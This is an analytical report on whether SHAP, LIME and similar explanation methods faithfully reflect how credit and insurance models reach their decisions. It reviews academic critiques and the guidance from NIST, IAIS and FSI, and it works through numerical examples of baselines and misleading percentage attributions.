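- The model could be any member of a rich family, one that includes functions made of straight-line pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.
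- The comparison data include values outside the range that the user is asking about.

The proof works because the attribution also depends on how the model behaves for inputs far from the applicant's. Someone could leave the model unchanged for balances between $2,000 and $6,000 and alter its output at higher balances until the attribution took any chosen value. A reader therefore cannot infer from the attribution alone how the model behaves between $2,000 and $6,000.

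The guarantee has to hold for every model in the family, so the theorem does not imply that SHAP is right half the time in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages, and proved that for one family of very simple curves with a single input, the attribution has the wrong sign in between 25% and 50% of cases.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (one on credit approval) and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they used attribution methods to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

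However, all these methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and the gradient gives the effect of a tiny change. For anything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. This can take many runs. In one illustration with ten features and a limit on how sharply the output can vary, reliably detecting whether the model responds to them takes about 20,000. But a bank that wants to know whether $14,000 would have been enough for one applicant can find out with a single run.

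### Irrelevant features with high scores

Shapley values may be unable to predict the effect of changes. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, showed that even exact values can also fail to identify the inputs that settled a particular decision.

Their standard for relevance comes from logic. A set of an applicant's features is sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the same output however the others vary. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

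*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The model has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely.

| A | B | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. While A stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever B does, so A is relevant and B is irrelevant. To apply the Shapley formula, first find the average output for each state of knowledge: 3/4 with nothing known, 1 with A known, 5/4 with B known, and 1 with both known. The shares are then

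$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac54\right)=0$$

$$\phi_B=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac54-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-1\right)=\tfrac14$$

B gets all the credit because learning A raises the expected output if A comes first and lowers it by the same amount if A comes second, so A's contributions cancel out. Someone who acted on this explanation would change B and find that the output stayed the same.

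Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked how often an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one across all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. This happened for at least one input in 61.72% of the functions, a figure that is easy to misquote as the share of explanations that are wrong. Each function has 16 possible inputs, and the problem arose in 105,184 of the 1,048,544 resulting cases, or about 10%. An irrelevant feature ranked first in 1.90% of functions. The survey gives every possible function equal weight, although most of them do not resemble a model that a bank would train. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the basic result to yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes examples with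 smooth, continuous outputs.

The same group proposes a replacement that keeps the Shapley formula but sets $v(S)$ to 1 if the inputs in $S$ are sufficient for the output and to 0 otherwise. In the example, A then gets 1 and B gets 0. In 2026 Létoffé and colleagues compared the new ranking with that of the SHAP software on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. They report "essentially no correlation", but average overlap ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a well-known dataset of iris flowers. *The Explanation Game* (2025) similarly reports that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all tests. Both comparisons treat the group's own definition as correct and measure how far SHAP departs from it, so they show that SHAP is unfaithful only if one accepts that definition.

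### Replies to the critics

One could answer that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. B has no effect when A is 1 but matters a great deal when A is 0, and a method that compares a case with the average will reflect that. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers this objection and replies that advocates had promised more. In an influential 2010 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. The critics seem right about how people would understand that sentence. The objection does defend the mathematics, but accepting it means conceding that a high Shapley value need not identify a reason for this decision.

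Another reply is that some bad explanations may come from approximation, since the SHAP software usually estimates Shapley values instead of computing them exactly. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, take roughly this view. As an input to scores for legal compliance, they rate exact SHAP values 5 out of 5 both for citing only features that influence the output and for missing none that do. They give LIME 2 on each and note that approximate versions of SHAP can be less faithful. The ratings are judgements based on the literature, and the researchers revised every one after ChatGPT drafted them. The ratings for exact SHAP are hard to reconcile with the example above, where the exact values credit features that don't influence the output and miss features that do. Better estimates would bring the software's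 results closer to the exact Shapley values, but that helps only if those values are the right target.

Choosing a better baseline, the comparison data that SHAP uses for absent features, is a more promising fix. In the balance-or-job example, each factor received 1/8 when half of all applicants had each problem. If only one in ten had each, the model would refuse 19% of applicants, and each factor would receive 0.405. The applicant and the model are the same in both cases, so the numbers mean little unless the lender states the comparison. Nair, Feng and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022 to choose the reasons in refusal letters by comparing each applicant with an approved one, in their illustration a strong applicant at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a comparison with someone who only just qualified, since the letter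 should show where the applicant fell short. Such a baseline makes the question clearer, but Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem still applies, because it covers any baseline that meets its conditions.

Some researchers have changed what attribution measures. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single features can fail even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features, but it also gives a positive result for attribution to whole groups. Létoffé and colleagues modified SHAP to explain whether the output stays the same instead of how large it is. On six small decision trees from the team's earlier critique, the standard software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified version did so in none. They warn that the modified version has no general guarantee.

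Attribution is most useful for limited questions. For a linear model with unrelated inputs, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the input's distance from its average, which is what most people would want to know. For a complex model, SHAP can accurately describe one way of dividing the difference between an applicant's score and the average score. LIME's "Posting" example shows that attribution can also raise suspicions for a developer to check. In each of these uses, the reader either knows what the number means or tests it before acting, but an applicant who receives only a list of reasons cannot do either.

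Supporters also point to SHAP's record. Létoffé and colleagues quote other researchers who mention its more than 34,000 citations by May 2025 and discoveries in leading journals, and reply that "rigor cannot be established by popularity". A discovery that researchers later confirmed by other means suggests that SHAP helped them look in the right place, but it is weak evidence that the explanation of any one decision is faithful.

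### Disagreement over how to measure faithfulness

Regulators have not been able to settle these arguments by scoring every method for faithfulness and requiring the best, and Shanklin and colleagues' 2026 paper suggests why. It examines sufficiency, comprehensiveness and six other criteria. One of the six, *infidelity*, treats the attributions as predictions of how much the model's score will change when inputs change, and averages the squared errors.

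In a constructed example, a model with four inputs gives a case a score of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations of the score are compared. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the inputs an explanation cites are the two to which it gives the highest numbers.

| Attributions to the four inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
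|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one of the three criteria. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one input but ranks last on the other two criteria. An attribution list can mean that removing an input would change the score by a given amount, that the listed inputs alone would support the score, or that the score would collapse without them. The criteria test different meanings, so the rankings differ without any measurement error.

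Faithfulness criteria also have practical problems. Most remove or replace inputs, so their results depend partly on how the model responds to unrealistic cases, the same weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which found some faithfulness metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite 2025 work by Azzolin and colleagues that questions whether faithfulness is even a sensible design goal for some networks that process graphs.

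Shanklin and colleagues are less pessimistic. They think the purpose of an explanation can narrow the choice of criterion, and they use the Wells Fargo procedure to show by how much. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley formula splits the 4 points equally between the first two factors, giving them 2 each, so a letter with room for two reasons cites the missed payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either cited one.

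Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this letter but make others worse. In the balance-or-job example, correcting either problem alone changes nothing, so the letter would list neither. US credit rules don't prescribe a method for selecting reasons, so a bank can follow the Shapley ranking exactly and still send a letter that gives an applicant no reason to check the one wrong entry in her file that caused the denial.

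## NIST: from a principle of explanation accuracy to the AI Risk Management Framework

A US lender that wants advice on whether its explanations are good enough might turn to NIST, the government's measurement and standards institute. In August 2020 NIST published a draft report on explainable AI (NISTIR 8312) and took comments until 15 October. It held a three-day online workshop in January 2021, which *NIST Explainable AI Workshop Summary* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) describes. NIST published the final report in September 2021 and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, in January 2023.

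### Four principles

The final version, by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, sets four conditions for systems that somebody intends or requires to be explainable. (It accepts that some systems need no explanations.)

1. **Explanation.** The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. **Meaningful.** The people who are supposed to receive the explanation can understand it.
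3. **Explanation accuracy.** The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output "and/or accurately reflects the system's process".
4. **Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle is deliberately undemanding, so an explanation can satisfy it and still be wrong, useless or unintelligible. The second principle rules out unintelligible explanations but not false ones. The letter that attributes a refusal to a low balance, when the real reason was the applicant's divorce, would satisfy both. It fails only the third principle, which is NIST's version of faithfulness.

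Phillips and colleagues also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. A bank may be right that an applicant would default and still give her a false account of how its model reached that conclusion. Testing the model's predictions against what borrowers later did would not reveal that the explanation was false.

NIST's accuracy principle requires an explanation to correctly reflect the reason for an output "and/or" the system's process, and the report defines "process" to include design procedures, workflow and documentation. A bank could send a rejected credit applicant a truthful account of how it built its model, give no reason for the refusal, and argue that it had met the principle. NIST probably wanted to cover descriptions of whole systems as well as single decisions. The CFPB's credit rules don't allow this, because they require the bank to give the actual reasons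 for the refusal.

NIST also allows an explanation to be accurate without being complete. A neuroscientist would describe the same finding differently to a colleague and to an undergraduate. "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" explains very little because people have to understand it fast. It is hard to decide when an omission is more than a simplification. An explanation can safely leave out the second decimal place of a risk score but not the factor that caused a refusal, and the report has no rule for the cases in between.

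People also do badly when judged by the same principles. Phillips and colleagues review research on "choice blindness", in which participants explain choices they never made. They conclude that people's accounts of their own decisions are largely unreliable, and offer this as a baseline for comparison. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a loan officer's stated reasons are always the real ones, but it doesn't make a false explanation in a bank's letter any more useful to the person who receives it.

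### No agreed way to measure accuracy

When the draft came out, a NIST news release quoted Phillips as saying, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability". A year later, the final report still described researchers as "in the process of developing" measures of explanation accuracy.

This bothered people who advise lenders. Hall (2020), in *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper*, wrote on behalf of bnh.ai, a firm of lawyers and data scientists, that the accuracy principle "comes tantalizingly close" to useful guidance but gives no concrete way to assess an explanation. Major lenders had told the firm that they feared spending years and millions of dollars on a method that would turn out to be inaccurate, unacceptable to regulators, or both. Hall suggested three checks that the firm had used itself:

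- Simulate data in which the real drivers of the outcome are known, and see whether the method finds them.
- Compare the explanations with those from an older, more transparent model, such as a logistic regression.
- Change the data or the model slightly, and see whether the explanations change a lot.

Unlike the draft, the final report has a separate section on evaluation, and it cites at least one of the papers that Hall had listed as missing. It describes about a dozen ways of testing the accuracy of explanations. Some researchers delete the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the classification score falls, while others retrain the model after the deletion and measure how much worse it performs. The report also includes the infidelity measure and the randomisation test for saliency maps.

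A lender still could not choose a test from this list. NIST recommends none of them and sets no pass mark, and some measure something other than accuracy. In one, people evaluate the explanations, although Jacovi and Goldberg had argued in 2020 that people cannot judge faithfulness this way. Another measures how far a counterfactual is from the original record, which would show whether $14,000 is a small change from $4,000 but not whether the bank would have approved the loan.

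A third method scores a simple explanatory model by how well it reproduces the complex model's outputs. Yet Phillips and colleagues had already noted, citing Lakkaraju and Bastani, that matching a model's predictions is not enough for explanation accuracy. If nearly everyone with a low balance is also new to their job, a simple model that uses only the balance could match the bank's decisions almost perfectly, even if the bank's model uses only time in the job.

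The accuracy principle stated an aim in 2021, and NIST was fairly open about that, describing the principles as a guide for future research and a "roadmap" for measurement. Anyone who cites the report as evidence that firms can already measure explanation accuracy is misreading it.

### What can go wrong with an inaccurate explanation

The final report also gained a section on risk. Explanations can reveal trade secrets, especially if someone pieces many of them together. Inaccurate explanations can cause people to misunderstand how a system works and make worse decisions than they would have made alone. For example, a face examiner comparing two photographs may reach the wrong conclusion if an algorithm wrongly indicates which parts of the face are useful. Phillips and colleagues warn that a false account in court of how an algorithm assessed a defendant could cause "a miscarriage of justice".

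These arguments are about what could happen and include no estimate of how often it does. In them, the person harmed is usually the one who acts on the explanation rather than the developer who produced it.

Another section covers deliberate deception. It describes Slack and colleagues' attack on LIME and SHAP, and "fairwashing", which Aïvodji and colleagues demonstrated in 2019. In fairwashing, the developer leaves the unfair model unchanged, searches for readable models that approximate it but treat groups more equally, and presents one of them as the explanation. An auditor who reads it sees fairer rules than those applied to applicants.

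Phillips and colleagues introduce these attacks by noting that an explanation without "100 percent explanation accuracy" can sometimes be exploited. Practically every post-hoc explanation falls short of that standard. The report therefore contains good reasons to distrust post-hoc explanations from a developer who has something to hide, but its descriptions of LIME and SHAP two pages earlier carry no warning, so readers have to make the connection themselves.

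### What the commenters wanted

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a leading advocate of inherently interpretable models, had asked for such a warning (Rudin 2020). She wrote that many people had found LIME's explanations misleading and that the method was suitable only for low-stakes decisions. She argued that simple models fitted to complex ones are approximations and should not be called explanations.

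Rudin's example was the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, software that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that this model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replied that COMPAS appears not to be linear. If its scores fall steeply with age among the young and then level off, a linear model will fit age badly, and race may make up for the error in that model even if COMPAS doesn't use race. This weakens ProPublica's inference, though COMPAS could still be biased.

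Rudin also objected to how the draft described her research. It attributed to her the claims that deep neural networks are inherently black boxes and that people should avoid them for high-stakes decisions. "This is absolutely NOT what these papers say!" she wrote. Her papers recommended *interpretable* neural networks for problems such as computer vision. According to Rudin, the draft also misdescribed a paper she co-wrote, saying it made decision lists more accurate when it was about taking costs into account.

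NIST took over much of the wording she proposed, but not all of it:

| | On black-box models in high-stakes decisions |
|---|---|
| Draft, as Rudin quotes it | Models must provide explanations that reveal their inner workings, and deep neural networks should be avoided |
| Rudin's correction | Never accept a black box, "even with explanations", unless someone can prove that no interpretable model is as accurate |
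| Final report | Avoid a black box unless one can prove that no interpretable model is as accurate |

The final version is much closer to Rudin's view than the draft was, but it omits her phrase "even with explanations", the part most relevant to a report about explanations. Without that phrase, a bank could conclude from the final sentence that adding SHAP to its model answers the objection, a reading that Rudin's wording rules out.

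Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020), all from the AI company Truera, wanted NIST to say more about accuracy, particularly the accuracy of estimated Shapley values. They asked for explanations that distinguish the features that drive a prediction from features that are merely correlated with them. They also stated that with Shapley values "you can get accurate model explanations even if the model is a blackbox".

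Those two claims differ, because even exact Shapley values can credit an input that had no effect on the decision. Most of the work that established this came after 2020, so Datta and colleagues were not ignoring it. They had a stake in the subject, though, since Datta and Sen had co-written a paper they cited in support. The final report does not contain their claim about Shapley values. If NIST had copied the claim, it would have vouched for the faithfulness of a particular method in an official document.

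The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a think tank, argued instead that the accuracy of a system's decisions matters more to users' trust than the accuracy of its explanations. Its main evidence was a 2019 German study in which 327 people used systems that detected offensive tweets. With a highly accurate system, any explanation lowered trust, accurate or not. With a moderately accurate system, accurate explanations did not affect trust, and less accurate ones lowered it.

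Accuracy matters because explanations do more than build trust. A refused applicant needs to know what to fix, and an auditor needs to know whether the bank used the applicant's marital status. In the study, users' trust was a poor guide to accuracy, which is a reason to test accuracy separately.

The think tank also reported that users distrusted an inaccurate classifier whatever explanation came with it, and inferred that misleading people might be difficult when a system is highly accurate. The finding was about inaccurate systems, so it doesn't support that inference. It also doesn't apply to fairwashing, in which a developer is trying to hide bias from an auditor rather than win trust.

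Several smaller requests, including some from Omaar and Castro's (2020) line-by-line comments for the think tank, had mixed results. Here, a "global" method explains a whole model, and a "local" one explains particular decisions.

| In the draft | Request | In the final report |
|---|---|---|
| "Self-explainable" models | Hall and Rudin: call them "interpretable" | "Self-interpretable" models |
| SHAP is a global method for regression, meaning the prediction of a number | Hall: it is local, and also works for classification, such as approve or refuse | SHAP is local, but still only for regression |
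| "Types of Explanations", a list of five purposes | Hall, and Omaar and Castro: change the title | "Purposes and styles of explanations", with new contents |
| The Fair Credit Reporting Act as a law requiring reasons | Omaar and Castro: remove it, because it does not make credit agencies share their rationale | Still there |

NIST may have had its own reasons for any of these changes. The abstract of the final report still mentions "five categories of explanation", which the rewritten section no longer contains. Hall had named the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the law behind the CFPB's rules on refusal letters, but the report's examples of legal requirements are still the Fair Credit Reporting Act and Article 13 of the EU's data protection law.

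In the comments, Haga, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, raised the problem of size that Lipton had described in 2016. A regression with thousands of variables is a perfectly accurate explanation of itself, but it is too large for anyone to understand. The final report acknowledges that accuracy and meaningfulness can conflict, and says that how to balance them depends on the circumstances.

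### A missing "not"

In its review of other people's principles, the final report states that Wachter and colleagues "argue that explanations do need to meet the explanation accuracy property". It then says that they consider counterfactuals sufficient and that counterfactuals need not reveal a model's inner workings. The passage makes sense only if the quoted sentence is missing a "not" before "need". Omaar and Castro, who commented on the corresponding lines of the draft, also understood them to mean that counterfactuals are enough.

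Someone who quotes the sentence alone would therefore attribute to Wachter and colleagues the opposite of what NIST apparently meant. Even with the "not" restored, the summary would be too strong. A true counterfactual correctly reflects something about why the model refused, so it arguably meets the first half of NIST's definition, but it need not describe the process, which the second half covers.

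### Into the Risk Management Framework

The National AI Initiative Act, which took effect in January 2021, required NIST to write a voluntary risk framework that included common definitions of characteristics such as explainability. The resulting framework lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and mentions trade-offs with predictive accuracy and privacy. It divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Explainability comes under one item in Measure, numbered 2.9.

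Nannini and colleagues were disappointed by the AI Risk Management Framework's treatment of explainability. They describe it as a coarse overview of terminology that refers readers to NIST's earlier reports, without describing methods in detail or setting specific requirements for particular users and contexts. They also think it is narrower than those reports because it presents explainability mainly as something to evaluate.

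On this reading, a reader of the framework reaches the accuracy principle through a reference to the 2021 report. The principle is less prominent than it was in that report, where it was one of four headings, but NIST has not withdrawn or contradicted it. How much the change matters depends on how firms use the framework. A team that follows the reference will read that an intelligible explanation can be false, while one that works down the list of measures may record that it has an explanation and move on, which satisfies only the first of the four principles.

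NIST published two reports on explainable AI in 2021, and the preprint of Nannini and colleagues' review swaps their numbers. It gives 8312 to David Broniatowski's April report on the psychology of explanation and 8367 to *Four Principles*. The title page of *Four Principles* has 8312, and its reference list gives 8367 to Broniatowski's report. The preprint summarises both reports correctly, but a reader who looked up 8367 to find the accuracy principle would open the report on psychology.

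### Two reports, two vocabularies

The two reports also use the key terms differently. In Nannini and colleagues' summary of the psychology report, an *interpretation* helps policymakers and ordinary users oversee a system, and an *explanation* helps developers debug and improve it, though they add that the report draws this distinction loosely. In *Four Principles*, an explanation is any evidence or reasoning about an output or process, and its audience may be a developer, a regulator or a loan applicant. *Four Principles* calls a model "self-interpretable" when a person can read it directly, which is close to what Rudin and Hall mean by "interpretable". It notes Broniatowski's view that interpretability and explainability are separate requirements, but defines only "explanation", "output" and "process".

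Suppose a bank's contract requires its software supplier to deliver an "interpretable" credit model, in line with NIST's publications. The supplier reads *Four Principles* and delivers a decision tree with 60 branches, but the bank has read the psychology report and expects something that tells customers what their results mean. If the contract says "explainable" instead, the supplier could reasonably deliver a debugging log for engineers when the bank expects the text of a refusal letter. Each side could cite a 2021 NIST report, and with either word the contract would not specify whether the reasons in the letter have to be true.

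## Shapley values and LIME in guidance for banks and insurers

NIST listed ways of testing explanations but did not say which explanation method to use. Some financial supervisors have been more specific. In July 2025 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which has members from more than 200 jurisdictions, named Shapley values and LIME as tools that could accompany a complex model, and drafted a sentence that an insurer might send to a customer. In September the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors, quoted the sentence in a paper and, a page later, gave five reasons to doubt explanations of this kind.

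### Why supervisors want explanations

Supervisors worry first about *model risk*, the chance that a firm will lose money because its model is wrong or its staff misuse it. For example, an insurer whose model underestimates how often new drivers crash will charge them too little. If nobody can see how the model sets prices, the insurer may not notice the mistake until the claims arrive. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, has pointed out that staff cannot critically assess results they cannot understand or reproduce (cited in the FSI paper *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio et al., 2025).

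Banks must also hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses. Regulators let some banks calculate the amount with their own models, and a model that understates the risk lets a bank hold too little. In 2001, the Basel Committee, which sets global banking standards, was preparing to allow this and warned that a "black box" that bank staff did not understand well would give no confidence in the results. It later withdrew the most advanced options for some kinds of risk and set minimum levels for some inputs and results.

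Customers need protection too. A model nobody understands may discriminate without anyone noticing, and the IAIS's core principles require insurers to handle claims fairly and transparently.

An explanation that serves one purpose may be useless for another. Someone checking a model for underpricing needs to know how it behaves across thousands of customers, while a customer wants to know the reason for their own price and what would lower it. The IAIS recognises this and recommends plain language for customers and technical detail for auditors. It also hopes that explanation tools will increase trust. That aim is riskier, because a plausible explanation can increase trust whether or not it is faithful to the model.

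### The insurance supervisors' sample sentence

The IAIS's *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) advises supervisors and adds no new requirements. It suggests several ways for insurers to keep their systems explainable. They could use only simple models, or use complex ones only to challenge and refine traditional ones. They could also deploy a complex model, provided they use tools such as Shapley values or LIME to explain it. The IAIS warns that even these "state-of-the-art tools" have limitations, which insurers should consider and document, but it doesn't say what most of them are.

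A table then gives an approach and a possible message to the customer for each of three uses of AI. For setting premiums, the approach is SHAP, and the message is that the premium was "influenced primarily by your driving history (40% impact)", followed by vehicle type at 30% and location at 20%.

The other two examples have different problems. For claims, the IAIS suggests a decision tree, which could supply an exact rule, such as "we check every claim made within 14 days of buying a policy", but the IAIS's sample message mentions only the "timing and nature of the incident". The vagueness may be deliberate, since an exact rule could teach people how to avoid fraud checks. For a customer service chatbot, the message is that the system is 85% confident in its answer. This could be useful if about 85% of answers given with that confidence are right, but it gives no reason for the answer.

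A supervisor reading the table would see a footnote repeating that the tools have technical limitations, but a customer who received the sentence would not see that footnote.

The wording changed during the consultation. The IAIS's *Draft Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2024) stated, in its section on explaining outcomes, that these tools "can explain why certain customers are offered different premiums". The final version restricts this to "certain AI systems" and says that insurers can use the tools to explain the differences. It also mentions limitations for generative AI. The statement that SHAP can explain why an insurer approved or denied a claim did not change. The table of sample messages is new to that section, so the people who commented on the draft section apparently never saw the 40% sentence.

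According to the IAIS's *Resolution of public consultation comments on draft Application Paper* (2025), the European Financial Congress, a Polish organisation, called LIME and SHAP inadequate for complex models. The Institute of International Finance, an industry association, thought it unwise to name particular methods because better ones might replace them. The IAIS replied that the methods were examples, not requirements, and made no edits in response to either comment.

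That is a fair answer about legal force. But a compliance officer who soon has to write to customers will probably find a ready-made sentence more useful than a principle, and this sentence is hard to use correctly.

### What "40% impact" could mean

Shapley values divide the difference between the customer's premium and a baseline, usually the average premium, among the model's inputs. Suppose her premium is $1,200 and the average is $1,000. If her driving history accounts for 40% of the $200 difference, it contributes $80, or about 7% of what she pays. She could not conclude from the 40% figure that her driving history accounts for $480 of her premium, that it raised the premium by 40%, or that a clean record would cut it by 40%.

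The insurer also has to decide how to handle negative numbers when it calculates the percentages. Suppose SHAP gives +$300 for her driving history, −$200 for her car and +$100 for her location, for a total of $200. Dividing each by the total gives 150%, −100% and 50%, which an insurer is unlikely to put in a letter. Ignoring the minus sign and dividing by $600 gives 50%, 33% and 17%. These look sensible, but the customer can no longer tell that her car lowered the premium. The IAIS's sentence omits whether each factor raised or lowered the price. Its figures add up to 90%, and the rest presumably belongs to factors that aren't listed.

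Another choice is whether to divide the premium increase in dollars or in logarithms, since many insurers calculate premiums by multiplying factors together. This may matter less. If a base premium of $500 doubles for a poor driving record and then rises by half for location, Shapley values attribute 62.5% of the increase to the record in dollars and 63.1% in logarithms.

The baseline can matter enormously. Consider an insurer that adds a surcharge, in dollars, of

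$$f(h,v)=100h+100hv$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a poor driving history and 0 for a good one, and $v$ is 1 for a powerful vehicle and 0 for an ordinary one. A poor history costs $100 in any car and another $100 in a powerful car. A powerful car costs nothing extra for someone with a good history. The customer has both a poor history and a powerful car, so she pays $200.

First compare her with someone who has neither. Adding the poor history first raises the surcharge by $100, and adding it after the car raises it by $200. The car adds nothing if it comes first and $100 if it comes second. The Shapley values are the averages:

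$$\phi_h=\tfrac12(100)+\tfrac12(200)=150,\qquad \phi_v=\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(100)=50$$

Her driving history therefore gets 75% and her car 25%. Other comparisons give different answers:

| Baseline customer $(h,v)$ | Baseline surcharge | Difference to explain | Share of driving history | Share of vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good history, ordinary car (0,0) | $0 | $200 | 75% | 25% |
| Good history, powerful car (0,1) | $0 | $200 | 100% | 0% |
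| Poor history, ordinary car (1,0) | $100 | $100 | 0% | 100% |

All three rows are exact Shapley values for the same customer and the same model. If the baseline customer also drives a powerful car, the car cannot account for any difference between the two customers, so its Shapley value is zero. An insurer could truthfully tell the customer that the impact of her driving history, as measured by SHAP, was 100%, 75% or 0%, depending on the baseline.

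SHAP software usually averages over many baseline customers. If half of them are of the first type and a quarter are of each of the other two types, her driving history gets 71%. If half instead have poor histories and ordinary cars, and a quarter are of each of the other two types, it gets 58%.

These percentages don't show her how to save money. With a good driving history she would pay no surcharge, and with an ordinary car she would pay half. Those savings are 100% and 50% of her surcharge, so a list of shares that adds up to 100% can't include both. The insurer could calculate them by running the model twice, once with each change, and explain the results to her in plain English.

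In February 2026 Raymond Sheh, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University speaking in a personal capacity, described some limits of SHAP to a book club of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state regulators coordinate. In his slides, *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation* (Sheh, 2026), he warned that SHAP values are unique only under certain assumptions and do not show what would happen after a small change. He also showed how SHAP can rely on unrealistic inputs. If a model uses height and age, SHAP may run it on one-year-olds who are six feet tall, and even give those results more weight than results for two-foot babies, because people who are six feet tall are more common in the data.

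An insurer that wanted to use SHAP honestly could write: "Your premium is $200 above our average. We attribute +$300 to your driving history, −$200 to your car and +$100 to your location." This explanation is less friendly than the IAIS's version, and the customer still can't learn from it what would lower her premium. But she can see what the insurer compared her with and which factors helped her.

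### How the FSI paper used the sentence

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote the IAIS's sentence in a footnote, as an example of what SHAP can explain to consumers. They do not repeat the warning that the IAIS had attached to its table. However, their summary of the IAIS's advice does mention the tools' limitations, and on the next page they list five:

- Explanations may not faithfully represent what the model did. They cite a 2019 paper by Rudin.
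- A small change in the data can produce a drastically different explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) found methods that alter the inputs, as LIME does, more prone to this than methods based on gradients.
- An explanation may not hold for a broader population. Molnar and colleagues (2020) are the source here.
- Nobody has a universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. For this they cite Bordt and colleagues (2022), on explanations in disputes between opposed parties.
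- A misleading explanation can look plausible, as Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed.

This is a better account of the research than the IAIS gave, and a reader can trace each point to a paper. The later document also has more caveats than the earlier one, although caveats often disappear when one official body summarises another.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues get a detail wrong when they write that Lakkaraju and Bastani showed how people can manipulate black-box models to give misleading explanations. That is closer to what Slack and colleagues did to fool LIME and SHAP. Lakkaraju and Bastani manipulated the explanations that people saw, as their subtitle, *Manipulating User Trust via Misleading Black Box Explanations*, suggests. The difference matters to an auditor, who would look in the model for the kind of deception Slack and colleagues used, and in the paperwork for the kind Lakkaraju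 and Bastani used.

The description of LIME by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues contains a larger error. LIME gives more weight to altered copies of the application that are more similar to the original, but they write that it gives higher weights to risk factors that produce outputs more similar to the original data. Someone who took this literally would rank the factors almost backwards, since a factor is usually unimportant if changing it barely changes the output.

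They also cite a 2020 paper by Dandl and colleagues as the source of Wachter and colleagues' example of the applicant with an income of £30,000. The wording stayed intact, so the second-hand reference did no harm in this case.

Their recommendations reflect the list of limitations more than the confident sentence. They would let regulators require explanation methods for black-box models, but suggest asking for several, since one may not be informative enough for a complex model. Where explanations fall short, they propose protections that would work even if SHAP were completely unfaithful. These include frequent checks that the model's outputs are stable, human oversight, and "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions. For capital calculations, regulators could also allow complex models only for certain risks, or set a stricter minimum for the results.

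But these safeguards don't test whether an explanation is faithful. The stability checks apply to the model's outputs, so a bank could pass them while sending customers false reasons. Using several methods helps only if somebody knows what to do when they disagree, and most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed did not. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also make no recommendation about stating percentages to customers, so the 40% sentence in their footnote goes uncorrected.

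In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, SHAP and feature importance were the most widely used explanation methods among British financial firms. Feature importance ranks inputs by their overall effect on a model's predictions. The survey measured use, so it does not show how many firms had tested the explanations or sent them to customers.

### Does explainability cost accuracy?

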